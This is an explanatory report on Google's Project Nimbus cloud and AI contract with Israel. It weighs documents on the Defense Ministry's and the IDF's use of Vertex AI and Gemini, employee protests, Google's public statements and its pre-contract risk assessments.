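# Reporting on Google's AI and Cloud Services for the Israeli Military, and How Google Workers Responded

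## What is Project Nimbus, and what was known about its military side before 2024?

Project Nimbus is a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli state. Between 2024 and 2026, Time, The Intercept, the Washington Post and other outlets published internal and contract documents on Google's dealings with Israel's Defense Ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which the ministry controls. The Intercept (2025) reported that a human rights consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal advised the company to withhold AI from the military. The documents mattered because Google had mostly described Nimbus in terms of civilian services, and because some of its employees had been objecting to the military side since 2021.

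Israeli officials announced at the start of Project Nimbus that the military was a customer. But before 2024, outsiders lacked details about what the military bought and on what terms.

### The contract

Work on Nimbus began in early 2019. A Finance Ministry body runs the project. *Nimbus Tender*, a page by Israel's Government Procurement Administration, lists the Defense Ministry and the IDF among the project's partners. In March 2021, before the government had picked a winner of the tender, *Israel's Project Nimbus* (Orbach, 2021) described a cloud for the entire public sector, "including the military".

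On 21 April 2021, the Finance Ministry named Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, the winners of the Nimbus tender over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The ministry said the project would provide "the government, the defense establishment and others with an all-encompassing cloud solution", a line that The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) later quoted. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* (2021) also listed the IDF alongside the ministries whose computing would move to the cloud.

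The price usually given for Project Nimbus is $1.2 billion, but this figure is imprecise. It is converted from a round 4 billion shekels, and reporters described that sum differently. Solomon, in *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*, gave it as the size of the tender. Globes gave it as the estimated cost of the data centres the two companies would build, and a wire report on NDTV called it their initial investment. None of the three split the sum between Google and Amazon, so it does not show Google's income from the Israeli state or from the Israeli military.

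The government announced the signed contracts in late May, again for the "public sector and military", as Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) put it. Google's own announcement, *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021), written by its vice president for public-sector sales worldwide, mentioned health care, transport and education but not defence. It did say that the agreement covered "all government entities from across the state", which includes the Defense Ministry. The term was seven years, and Israel may extend it to as many as 23. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) later wrote that Google "routinely downplays the military elements", as it had already done in the 2021 announcement.

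Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, was more forthcoming. He told Orbach (2021), in *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, that the company had met all the standards set "by the government and the military", and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had been involved in the bid and had approved it. So Google's leadership knew in 2021 that the military had helped set the requirements.

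Israel wanted its data stored in Israel, under Israeli law. Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies were to serve the government from Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany until the local sites were ready. It also reported a Finance Ministry lawyer's statement that the companies could not halt the service or refuse it to particular agencies. Google opened its Tel Aviv "region", its term for a cluster of data centres, in 2022, according to CTech's *Google launches new Cloud Region in Israel*.

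Much of what runs on such a system is routine. Google Cloud, for example, announced through PR Newswire that it would help Israel's rabbinical courts develop applications for the public. In The Media Line's *Google’s Project Nimbus a ‘Game-Changer’ for Israel, Tech Experts Say*, Israeli technology executives said the project had nothing to do with surveillance. They were right that a government cloud is mainly a way to move ministries off ageing servers. But a general-purpose system does not rule out particular uses, and the IDF was a listed user.

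### What a cloud customer buys, and what the provider sees

A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres. Customers use them over a network to store data and run programs, and pay for what they use. Engineers call any such program or body of data a workload. The provider also sells ready-made software services, and AI services are now among the main ones.

Before a large organisation moves work into a provider's cloud, it usually builds a landing zone, its own secured and preconfigured entry point. According to Google Cloud's guide, a landing zone sets out who may log in, how departments divide up resources, how the organisation's network connects to Google's, which activity is logged and which account pays. The guide recommends building it before the first serious workload and warns that this can take weeks. A landing zone is therefore good evidence that a customer means to move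 work into the cloud, but not of what that work is.

Vertex AI is Google's service for training AI models and applying them to a customer's own data. It includes AutoML, which lets customers train a model on their own images or tables without writing code, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex AI*. (Google renamed the service Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), but the documents on Israel use the old name.) Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which handle text, images, audio and video. Customers can use Gemini through Vertex AI, according to Google Cloud's documentation.

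A ministry that wants to know what is in a hundred thousand audio recordings could upload them to storage inside its landing zone. It could then use Vertex AI to send each one to a Gemini model, with an instruction to transcribe the speech and label the subject, and save the answers in a table that its staff can search. If the labels are poor, the ministry could have people sort a few thousand recordings by hand and train its own model on them.

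Those steps are identical whether the recordings are complaints to a benefits hotline or intercepted phone calls. To bill the ministry, Google has to know how much storage it fills and how heavily it uses each service, but not what anyone said on the recordings. Google has also promised customers not to look at their data. Google Cloud's *Creating trust through transparency* says that customers own their data and that Google encrypts it by default and guards against access by its own insiders. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation* describes controls meant to prevent Google staff from accessing customer data without the customer's explicit consent, and a log of what staff do when they access it. Maoz made the same promise to Israel in the Orbach interview: "We don't own the data, we don't look at it and don't read it."

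This privacy is the main attraction for a bank or a hospital, but it also makes it hard for a provider that forbids certain uses to tell when a customer breaks the rules. One Google employee told The Intercept in 2022 that the company had "no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing". That is a little too strong, since staff can access a customer's systems with permission, and a customer who asks for help usually has to describe the problem. Otherwise, it is close to right.

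### The 2022 training materials

The first documents on the AI side of Nimbus came out in July 2022, from a publicly accessible training portal for Nimbus users. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, found the portal's address in Israeli contracting papers and passed it to The Intercept. The portal held slides, documents and recorded webinars.

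According to these materials, Google was offering Israeli government customers the full set of machine-learning tools on its cloud. Some could detect faces, categorize images and track objects in video. Others offered sentiment analysis, which purports to read emotion from faces, voices or writing. The materials also mentioned courses for particular agencies on the teaching site Coursera, with the Ministry of Defense as the example.

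Google's ready-made image service, Cloud Vision, can detect a face in a picture, but Google had limited it so that it would not identify the person. AutoML had no comparable limit. A customer could use it to train a model on its own data for nearly any purpose, then download the model and run it on a device in the field with no connection to Google. Liz O'Sullivan, who headed the AI auditing company Parity, pointed out that a body camera or a phone could become a surveillance tool this way and that "Google may not even know it's happening".

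The materials gave reason to doubt the tools' accuracy. One slide showed Cloud Vision's analysis of the entrance to Luna Park in Sydney, which is an enormous grinning face. The software rated every emotion on its list "very unlikely". It gave a confidence of 83 percent that the amusement park was a place of worship and 64 percent that it was an amusement park. In a webinar, an audience member asked whether Nimbus could help tell if a person was lying. "I'm a bit scared to answer that question," the Google engineer replied, apparently joking, and then said that in principle it could. A colleague added that it would take a great deal of the right data. Researchers regard automated lie detection as junk science, and Microsoft had announced only the month before that it would stop offering emotion detection. Inaccurate tools can still harm the people they are used on, and O'Sullivan worried that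 governments would field "shoddy surveillance systems that only seem like they work".

The documents The Intercept reported on in 2022 are weak evidence about the IDF. The Intercept noted that they gave no specifics on how Israel would use Nimbus, and that most of them looked like the standard teaching material Google gives cloud customers everywhere, in a few cases with an Israeli flag added to the logo. The Defense Ministry appeared as an example of an agency whose staff could take courses, which doesn't show that they used the tools. In 2025, The Intercept accurately summarised its earlier story as showing that the tools had been "made available" to state customers including the Ministry of Defense. The 2022 article doesn't include Google's account because the company did not respond to a request for comment.

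The case for concern rested on the Israeli military's existing surveillance. In 2021, The Washington Post reported on Blue Wolf, a secret military programme that monitored Palestinians with a network of cameras and smartphones equipped for facial recognition. The report showed that the military wanted this kind of technology, but not that Google had supplied it.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

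Google had a published policy on such uses because its own employees had pushed for one. In April 2017 the US Defense Department launched Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google became a contractor. A year later more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote (The Washington Times, 2018), and they asked for a public commitment that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Some employees quit, but *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number in the dozens, while *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) put it at "several".

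Management gave way on the contract and partly on the commitment. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, days after Google confirmed that it would not renew its work on drone footage. Google pledged not to pursue AI likely to cause overall harm, or weapons and other technology meant to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and any application "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025.

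This was narrower than what the employees had asked for, which was that Google stay out of war. In the same post, Pichai wrote that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reports that these areas included cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The limits applied to how the technology was used, so an army could remain a customer.

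That makes the principles hard to apply to Nimbus. Google had developed its Maven technology for a task it knew about, so managers and staff could argue over whether the task was acceptable. Under Nimbus, it sold general tools to a whole government, which chose the tasks itself. One employee told The Intercept in 2022 that Google read the principles so narrowly that they did not apply to buyers of its cloud services. If that was the company's reading, it was understandable, because a general image classifier is not a weapon and Google could hardly vouch for every use of one. But it would also exempt a classifier that the customer had trained on drone footage, which is roughly what the Maven dispute started over.

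### The start of No Tech for Apartheid

Objections to Nimbus began before the project was widely known. In May 2021, during eleven days of fighting that killed more than 250 people, the vast majority of them in Gaza, over 250 Google employees wrote to the company's executives about its contracts with "institutions that support Israeli violations of Palestinian rights", giving the IDF as an example. Data Center Dynamics reported that they wanted Google to end such contracts, while the Times of Israel, in an article that NoCamels reposted, reported that they had asked for a review. In July, Maoz answered for the Israeli side of the business, telling Orbach that Google respected its employees' opinions but that those opinions "don't affect the way we run our business".

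On 12 October 2021 the Guardian published an open letter from workers at Google and Amazon. Nearly 100 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it by then, according to Common Dreams (2021), but they withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes their argument that the technology would make Israel's treatment of Palestinians "even crueler and deadlier". They also argued that it would assist surveillance, unlawful data collection and the growth of settlements. These were forecasts, made before Google's data centres in Israel had opened and nine months before the training materials came to light.

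The workers asked Google and Amazon to "reject this contract and future contracts that will harm our users", according to the closing lines reproduced by Israel National News. They also wanted both companies to cut all ties with the Israeli military. The full text, reprinted by the Wisconsin Muslim Journal, called on the companies to stop contracting with "any and all militarized organizations in the US and beyond". In the US, the signatories named the Defense Department, the immigration enforcement agency ICE and the police. Their demand was a broader version of the one in the Maven letter, but far fewer Google workers signed it.

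Two American advocacy groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, built a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid around the workers' demands. The name refers to the accusation of apartheid that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have made against Israel. From the beginning, the campaign brought together employees who could speak about the products and outside organisers whose jobs were not at risk.

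The risk to employees became a public dispute in 2022. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager for Google's educational products, had been one of the few to oppose Nimbus under her own name. In March she said that Google had retaliated by giving her 17 days to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her position. She complained to the company and to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases. The board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence. In July she told The Intercept that Google had still told its staff nothing about the contract's scope. She resigned at the end of August, still maintaining that Google had ordered the transfer because of her activism.

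## What do the documents show that Google supplied to Israel's military?

Israel's Defense Ministry was a Google Cloud customer by March 2024, and Google employees had been working to get it more access to AI services since the first weeks of the war in Gaza. In July 2024, someone with an IDF email address was using Gemini to analyse aerial footage. These facts come from documents that reporters wrote about between April 2024 and February 2026. The documents contain very little about how the military used Google's services, and none connects a Google service to a particular strike or operation.

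### The Defense Ministry's landing zone

On 12 April 2024, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract, dated 27 March, between Google and Israel's defense ministry. It was the first public evidence of a contract with the ministry as a Google Cloud customer. Israel was then six months into the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and had killed over 30,000 Palestinians in Gaza, according to The Intercept.

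According to the draft, the ministry had already "established a Google Cloud Landing Zone infrastructure" to move applications onto Google's platform. The ministry now wanted to open this landing zone to "multiple units and sub-units", an expansion the draft called phase 2. The draft did not explicitly describe a first phase, but it mentioned earlier work Google had done for the ministry.

Google's consultants were to help design the expanded system, guide the ministry in building it and automate parts of it. TIME wrote that the ministry wanted its units to have access to "automation technologies". In landing-zone work, automation usually refers to scripts, rather than AI, that set up each new unit's accounts, permissions and network connections. The draft's plan for separate "automation modules" for different units, along with security and governance practices, fits that meaning. Such consulting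 makes it easier for many parts of an organisation to start using a cloud, including its AI services. TIME found nothing in the contract about which military applications, if any, the ministry ran on Google Cloud.

The price was over $1 million for a year of consulting, starting on 14 April. That sum does not include what the ministry spent on storage and computing. Google took 15 percent off its original consulting price because of the "Nimbus framework", which means Google itself treated work for the Defense Ministry as part of Nimbus.

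Neither side had signed the version that TIME saw. On 27 March a Google employee asked for a copy ready to sign and commented that the signatures would be "completed offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal". So Google's staff expected the deal to go through, but the draft doesn't show that it did, or that the consultants ever started. The evidence for the existing landing zone is stronger, because the draft mentioned it as background and it did not depend on the contract being signed. Google declined to comment on the contract, and the ministry did not respond to TIME.

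### The arms makers in the tender

On 1 May 2024 The Intercept reported on a 63-page Israeli government tender document, in Hebrew, that sets out the rules for how Israeli agencies buy services through Nimbus. Israel first published it in 2021 and updated it as recently as October 2023. One appendix lists the bodies "required to purchase" such services from the winning bidders. The list includes the Bank of Israel, the Israel Airports Authority and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI).

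Both companies supplied weapons for the war. Rafael makes the Iron Dome air-defence system and the Spike family of missiles, which includes shoulder-fired and aircraft-carried versions. IAI makes the Heron, a drone that the Israeli Air Force uses for surveillance and air strikes in Gaza, often with Spike missiles on board. The list also includes IAI's subsidiary Elta Systems, which mostly makes electronic surveillance equipment.

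Rafael and IAI are required to use Google or Amazon only if they need cloud services, and even then they can ask two government committees for an exemption. The tender does not specify which services the arms makers need or which of the two companies is to provide them. The only purchase that The Intercept could point to was from Amazon. In June 2023, Rafael announced that it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to AWS. The tender therefore shows that arms makers could become Google's customers under Nimbus, but not whether they did.

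Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies the anthropology of technology, told The Intercept that military operations depend on wider data and communications systems, and that supplying these to weapons makers "arguably implicates Google in the operations that its services support, however indirectly". By her argument, it makes little difference which services Rafael buys. But many people would see a difference between hosting an arms maker's payroll and hosting its missile designs, and the tender doesn't show what Google hosts for Rafael, which is the fact that would matter most to them.

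The Intercept also found a spreadsheet of other companies' software that Nimbus users can get through the two providers' online marketplaces. Google's part of the list included Foundry, a data-analysis tool made by the US defence and intelligence contractor Palantir. Palantir markets Foundry mainly as civilian software, though US Special Operations Command and Britain's Royal Navy use it. The journalist James Bamford had reported in The Nation that the Israeli military made extensive use of Palantir software for targeting in Gaza. The listing does not show that the military bought Foundry through Nimbus, and the military could have got its Palantir software directly from the company.

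### Requests for Vertex AI and Gemini

The best evidence on AI comes from inside Google's cloud division. On 21 January 2025, The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack* drew on internal documents covering about a year, starting just after the Hamas attack. (Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, owns the Post, as the newspaper disclosed in the article. Amazon is both Google's partner in Nimbus and its competitor for the military's business.)

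In the weeks after 7 October 2023, the Defense Ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex AI. A Google employee passed its requests on to colleagues who could act on them, and warned in one document that the military would turn to Amazon if Google did not quickly provide more access. In mid-November the employee thanked a co-worker for helping handle the ministry's request.

A customer with an account can still need the provider's approval for more access. Cloud companies cap how much of an AI service each customer may use, partly because the chips that run the models are scarce, and they often release new models to selected customers first. The Post did not specify which kind of access the ministry wanted. Its account implies that the ministry was already using Vertex AI, because it says the ministry wanted to expand its use.

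The requests continued in the spring and summer of 2024, when Google employees asked for additional access to AI technology, this time for the IDF. In late November, one employee asked for access to Gemini because the IDF wanted to build its own AI assistant to process documents and audio.

The Post's subheading stated that Google had "fulfilled requests from Israel's military for more access to AI tools", but the article mostly describes employees asking for that access. The nearest thing to a confirmation is the thank-you note. People do not usually thank a colleague for helping with a request that the company has turned down, so Google probably gave the ministry at least some of what it wanted in 2023. The Post reported no outcome for the 2024 requests. Google, Amazon and the IDF all declined to comment.

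The documents state a function for only one project, the assistant for documents and audio, and that function is broad. In the summer of 2024, a senior IDF official told the Post that the military was testing generative AI from several companies. One use was to scan audio, video and text from the IDF's own systems for an audit of its operations before the Hamas attack. The assistant would suit that job well. It would also suit intelligence work, since Fortune (2025) reported that the Israeli military uses AI to search intercepted communications for suspicious speech. The request for Gemini is consistent with both uses, and also with routine office work.

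A military request for Gemini is also awkward because of the model's origins. Gemini comes from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that grew out of Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind. The Post recalled a 2015 interview in which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the terms of the purchase barred Google from ever using DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Hassabis now leads all of Google's AI development.

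### A support ticket about aerial footage

The most specific document is a confidential whistleblower complaint that a former Google employee filed in August 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), published on 1 February, was based on the complaint and the internal Google documents attached to it.

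In July 2024, Google's cloud division received a customer support request from an IDF email address. The sender wanted Gemini to be more reliable at identifying objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and reported a bug that sometimes made the analysis fail. The name on the request matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that helped sponsor a 2024 conference called "IT for IDF". According to the complaint, CloudEx is an IDF contractor, and the request also went to a Google employee who worked on the IDF's Google Cloud account.

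Google's support staff made suggestions and ran their own tests. After several messages, the CloudEx employee reported that the problem had resolved itself. The documents therefore show that Google's staff tried to help with a task much like Project Maven's analysis of drone footage, but not that Google fixed the problem.

The whistleblower argued that this broke the AI Principles, whose limits on weapons and surveillance were still in force at the time, and that Google had misled investors by acting against policies it had repeated in its federal filings. The former employee said the company's ethics reviews were generally robust but accused it of a "double standard" on Israel and Gaza. Anyone can file a complaint with the SEC, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation. The SEC declined to comment.

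Google disputed the allegations but not the existence of the ticket. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had answered "a general use question" with the standard help-desk information any customer would get, and had given no further technical assistance. The spokesperson said the account behind the ticket spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

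The first half of this reply is plausible. Support staff routinely try to reproduce a customer's bug, so the internal tests are compatible with ordinary help-desk service. The second half overstates the case. The Post noted that Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service tracks objects in video free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 a month would cover nearly 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes. Gemini is a different product with different prices, so this is only a rough guide. Although 39 hours is very little for an air force that watches Gaza constantly, it is plenty for a contractor to test whether the software can recognise a tank.

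A small bill doesn't settle whether the use was acceptable. It also covers only one account, and the IDF may have had others. The ticket shows that at least one user with an IDF address had Gemini four months before the Google employee's request of November 2024, which suggests that the later request was for more than a first trial.

The complaint linked the footage to Israel's operations in Gaza but cited no specific evidence. The list of objects does little to support the link. Most of the armoured vehicles in Gaza were Israel's own, so the video could equally have come from an exercise or another front.

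Taken together, the documents support some deliveries much better than others:

| Service | Source | Evidence that Google supplied it | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing zone, in place by March 2024 | TIME | Strong: the draft contract mentions it as already existing | Moving the ministry's applications to Google Cloud |
| Consulting, due to start in April 2024 | TIME | Moderate: an unsigned draft and a comment about signing offline | Opening the landing zone to more units |
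| Cloud services for Rafael and IAI | The Intercept | None: only a duty to buy from Google or Amazon | None |
| More Vertex AI, October and November 2023 | The Washington Post | Fairly strong: existing use and a thank-you note | None |
| More AI for the IDF, spring and summer 2024 | The Washington Post | Weak: requests without a reported outcome | None |
| Gemini, July 2024 | The Washington Post | Strong: a support ticket from someone already using it | Recognising objects in aerial footage |
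| Gemini, November 2024 | The Washington Post | Weak: a request without a reported outcome | An assistant for documents and audio |

### Did the military use Google's services in the fighting?

Israeli officials have come closer to explaining what Google supplied to Israel's military than any of Google's documents. Gaby Portnoy, who headed Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that thanks to the Nimbus cloud, "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting". He said these things played a significant part in the victory, but added, "I will not elaborate." The Washington Post took the remarks from People and Computers, the Israeli outlet that hosted the conference.

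Portnoy was a senior official in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to invent a military role for a government cloud. But he was promoting a large state project to a technology audience, and he did not name a system, a unit or a company. Nimbus has two suppliers, Google and Amazon, so everything he had in mind could have been running on Amazon's cloud.

On 10 July 2024, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky acknowledged that the army was using civilian technology companies' cloud storage and AI services in the war in Gaza. Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that handles data processing for the whole army, was speaking at the same "IT for IDF" conference that CloudEx sponsored. The Google Cloud logo appeared twice on her slides, along with those of Amazon and Microsoft. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording of the speech for an investigation that Responsible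 Statecraft republished.

According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of that investigation, military intelligence kept its surveillance data on Gaza's population, including billions of audio files, mainly with Amazon. On rare occasions, the military used this data to confirm air strikes meant to kill particular people. It also bought AI tools for military purposes from Google and Microsoft. The reported link to air strikes therefore concerned Amazon's cloud, while the claim about Google was general.

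TIME wrote in 2024 that there was "no evidence Google Cloud technology is being used for targeting purposes". The Post reported in 2025 that its documents did not indicate how the military had used Google's AI, which can also automate administrative work far from the front. Both newsrooms had good reason to report a combat use if they had found one. But sales drafts and access requests are unlikely to record such a use, because an employee arranging more capacity for a customer doesn't need to write down what the customer will do with it and, given how little Google sees of its customers' work, may not know.

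No one has published an account of Google's work for the Israeli military that identifies a particular unit, the data involved and the service used, as reporters have for Microsoft. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the military was storing phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off a Defense Ministry unit's access to some services, according to the Post.

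Habsora, an AI system that the IDF developed itself, often comes up in arguments about Nimbus. Its hundreds of algorithms analyse material such as intercepted communications and satellite images to produce coordinates of possible targets, such as tunnels or rockets. The IDF used it to give commanders thousands of targets in Gaza, although some commanders doubted its accuracy and others worried that officers trusted it too much. The Post could not establish whether Habsora or its development had involved any commercial cloud. TIME's point that an AI targeting system would probably need some kind of cloud computing is reasonable, but the military also has its own computers.

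On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military was using facial recognition in Google Photos, a consumer app for storing pictures, to identify Palestinians in Gaza and put together a "hit list". This is a more concrete wartime use than anything in the Nimbus documents, but the app has no known connection to Nimbus. Anyone with a Google account can use it, so the military would not have needed a government contract or help from Google's cloud staff. Google would not say whether it allowed such use, according to The Intercept.

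## Do Google's public statements fit the documents?

Most of Google's standard statement on Project Nimbus can be literally true even though the Israeli military is a customer. The claim that Google's own rules govern how Israel uses the service fits the documents worst.

### The successive wordings

TIME published an early version of Google's statement on 8 April 2024. A Google spokesperson said that Nimbus was for work that ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education" ran on Google's commercial platform. The spokesperson added that Google's work was "not directed at" any "highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Two days later TIME asked about the draft contract with the Defense Ministry, and Google declined to comment further.

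By July, Google's statement no longer listed the civilian ministries. Google now told Wired that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and it repeated this word for word to TIME in August, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*, published on 2 December 2024. By then the denial had also changed, and covered "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". In April, Google had denied only military work that was sensitive or classified. The new denial seems stronger because it also covers unclassified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

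Google's replies then got shorter. In December 2024, spokesperson Atle Erlingsson told The Intercept that Google had been "very clear about the Nimbus contract, what it's directed to" and the terms that governed it. "Nothing has changed," he added. His reply did not repeat Google's earlier descriptions of what the contract was for.

### What "not directed at" leaves open

The list of ministries in Google's April statement was misleading because it left out the Defense Ministry, which Google had expected to be its biggest Nimbus customer. The list was not false, because it gave the civilian ministries only as examples. The New York Times reported the forecast in December 2024 from internal documents, in an article that also ran in Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Google expected $525 million from the Defense Ministry between 2021 and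 2028, $208 million from the rest of the central government, and $1.26 billion in total, including business from local governments and health care providers. The Defense Ministry therefore made up about 42 percent of the forecast total and more than 70 percent of the central government's part. The article did not report what the ministry had actually paid.

Chief executive Sundar Pichai made a similar statement to Bloomberg, quoted in KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus*, describing Nimbus as a request for proposals from Israel's Finance Ministry. The ministry did run the tender, but this is not a full account of who uses the cloud.

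The phrase "Israeli government ministries" is also imprecise. It covers the Defense Ministry but not Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, which Google's internal files list as a user. The Intercept reported on those files in *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, published on 12 May 2025. The article named two other customers that are not ministries: the Israel Land Authority, whose work includes distributing land in the occupied West Bank, and the arms maker IAI. It did not describe what IAI bought, but it did identify IAI as a customer, whereas the tender showed only that IAI had to use Google or Amazon if it needed cloud services.

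The documents are mostly consistent with the term "commercial cloud", since the Defense Ministry's landing zone was an entry point to Google's ordinary platform, but some of the arrangements around that platform were highly unusual. The internal files describe a Classified Team of Israeli nationals at Google with security clearances, who would receive information from Israel that they could not share with the company. They were to train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills "tailored to specific threats". At the time, Google Cloud did not offer any other country this way of sharing sensitive information. The team's purpose could have been to protect the data centres from attack rather than to help with military operations, but The Intercept's account does not make clear which it was.

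"Not directed at" is the hardest phrase to test, because it describes a contract's purpose and Nimbus is a contract for general computing services. An electricity company could truthfully say that its contract with an army is not directed at weapons, even if the army uses the power to repair missiles. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, used the phrase in this sense when an employee asked about Nimbus at a staff meeting on 30 October 2024. According to a transcript obtained by The Intercept, he said the contract was directed at "our public cloud work, not at specific military classified sensitive information". He did not rule out military use of Nimbus, or say that the military could not put such material on Google's cloud.

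Read this way, the phrase is consistent with the landing zone and the requests for Vertex AI and Gemini. The July 2024 support ticket comes closer to contradicting it, because recognising soldiers and armoured vehicles from the air is relevant to weapons on any ordinary reading. But one user's activity doesn't show what the whole contract was for, and almost no evidence about how the services were used could show that.

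Google's internal files support its denial about classified work. According to the files, Nimbus would carry unclassified workloads from the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified ones. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite. The denial may therefore be accurate about Nimbus, but it does not rule out classified work for Israel under another contract.

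The claim about "highly sensitive" workloads has less support. One Israeli document on the Nimbus software marketplace allows agencies to move in "vital systems of high sensitivity level", but it doesn't show that any have done so.

### Whose rules apply?

Google Cloud's standard terms forbid uses that violate other people's legal rights or that can cause death or serious harm. If these terms applied to the IDF in the usual way, they would seriously limit what it could do with the service.

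On 10 December 2020, before Google bid for the contract, Edward du Boulay, a company lawyer, warned executives by email that if Google won, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He wrote that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel breached the rules on permitted uses.

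The Israeli government's 63-page overview of the contract, which The Intercept reviewed, fits that warning. According to the overview, Israel rewrote the suppliers' service agreements, and only this adjusted version governs what its agencies use. The government "may make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. For marketplace software, Israel explicitly excluded "permitted use" rules.

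In October 2024, by contrast, Walker had told staff that everything on Google's public cloud "is subject to our Acceptable Use Policy and our Terms of Service". Erlingsson declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the adjusted terms, and Israel's Finance Ministry refused to release them because they were confidential.

Walker's answer could still be partly right, because the adjusted terms may repeat some of Google's rules. The New York Times reported that Israel did not add the AI Principles to the contract but said Google could suspend customers who broke its Terms of Service or Acceptable Use Policy. The Intercept's 2025 article also indicates that Israel agreed to abide by the Acceptable Use Policy, so Google's statement that ministries "agree to comply" has some basis.

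An internal Google report suggests that the policy was mainly aimed at illegal content such as sexual imagery and computer viruses. It called the risk of a violation "relatively low" because the Israeli government "should not be posting harmful content itself". It also warned that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" would prevail. The policy is therefore a weak safeguard against misuse by the government.

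### What Google knew before it signed

Google's executives knew about most of these limits before the company won the contract. In January 2021, lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the deal's risks for them. The New York Times first reported on part of these assessments, and The Intercept later published more of them, along with a follow-up report that Google drafted after winning the contract.

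The first assessment warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with its software. Google could not restrict what kinds of information the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose legal under the law that applied to them. The assessment also warned that Google's services could facilitate human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and harm the company's reputation.

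Cloud providers normally have limited visibility into how customers use their services, as Google's promises to other customers show. The contract also limited what Google could do if it learned of abuse, which was a more unusual problem.

Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Google hired to examine the human rights risks, recommended withholding machine learning and other AI tools from the Israeli military. Google did not withhold them, although according to the Times it had taken that approach with sensitive customers in other countries. BSR also wanted Google to check that customers used the services as intended and to write the AI Principles into the contract, but Israel did not accept the principles.

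Google estimated that a cloud data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, far more than the forecast for Nimbus, because the estimate included sales to banks and to companies such as the drug maker Teva. According to the first report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the bid with full understanding of the risks. According to the follow-up report, Israel could extend the contract to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

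A risk assessment is supposed to list possible problems, and these files don't show that any of them occurred. Google's staff also recommended seeking additional assurances from Israel, but The Intercept could not establish whether Israel gave them. Google told the Times that it followed "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which included compliance with its AI Principles.

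The files may matter legally because they record what Google foresaw. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer who reviewed portions of them, told The Intercept that a court would ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software was enabling atrocities. *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025), published by his employer, the Asser Institute, adds that companies should reassess such risks when circumstances change, as they did in October 2023. But that recommendation comes from voluntary United Nations principles, and there is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible for a military's crimes.

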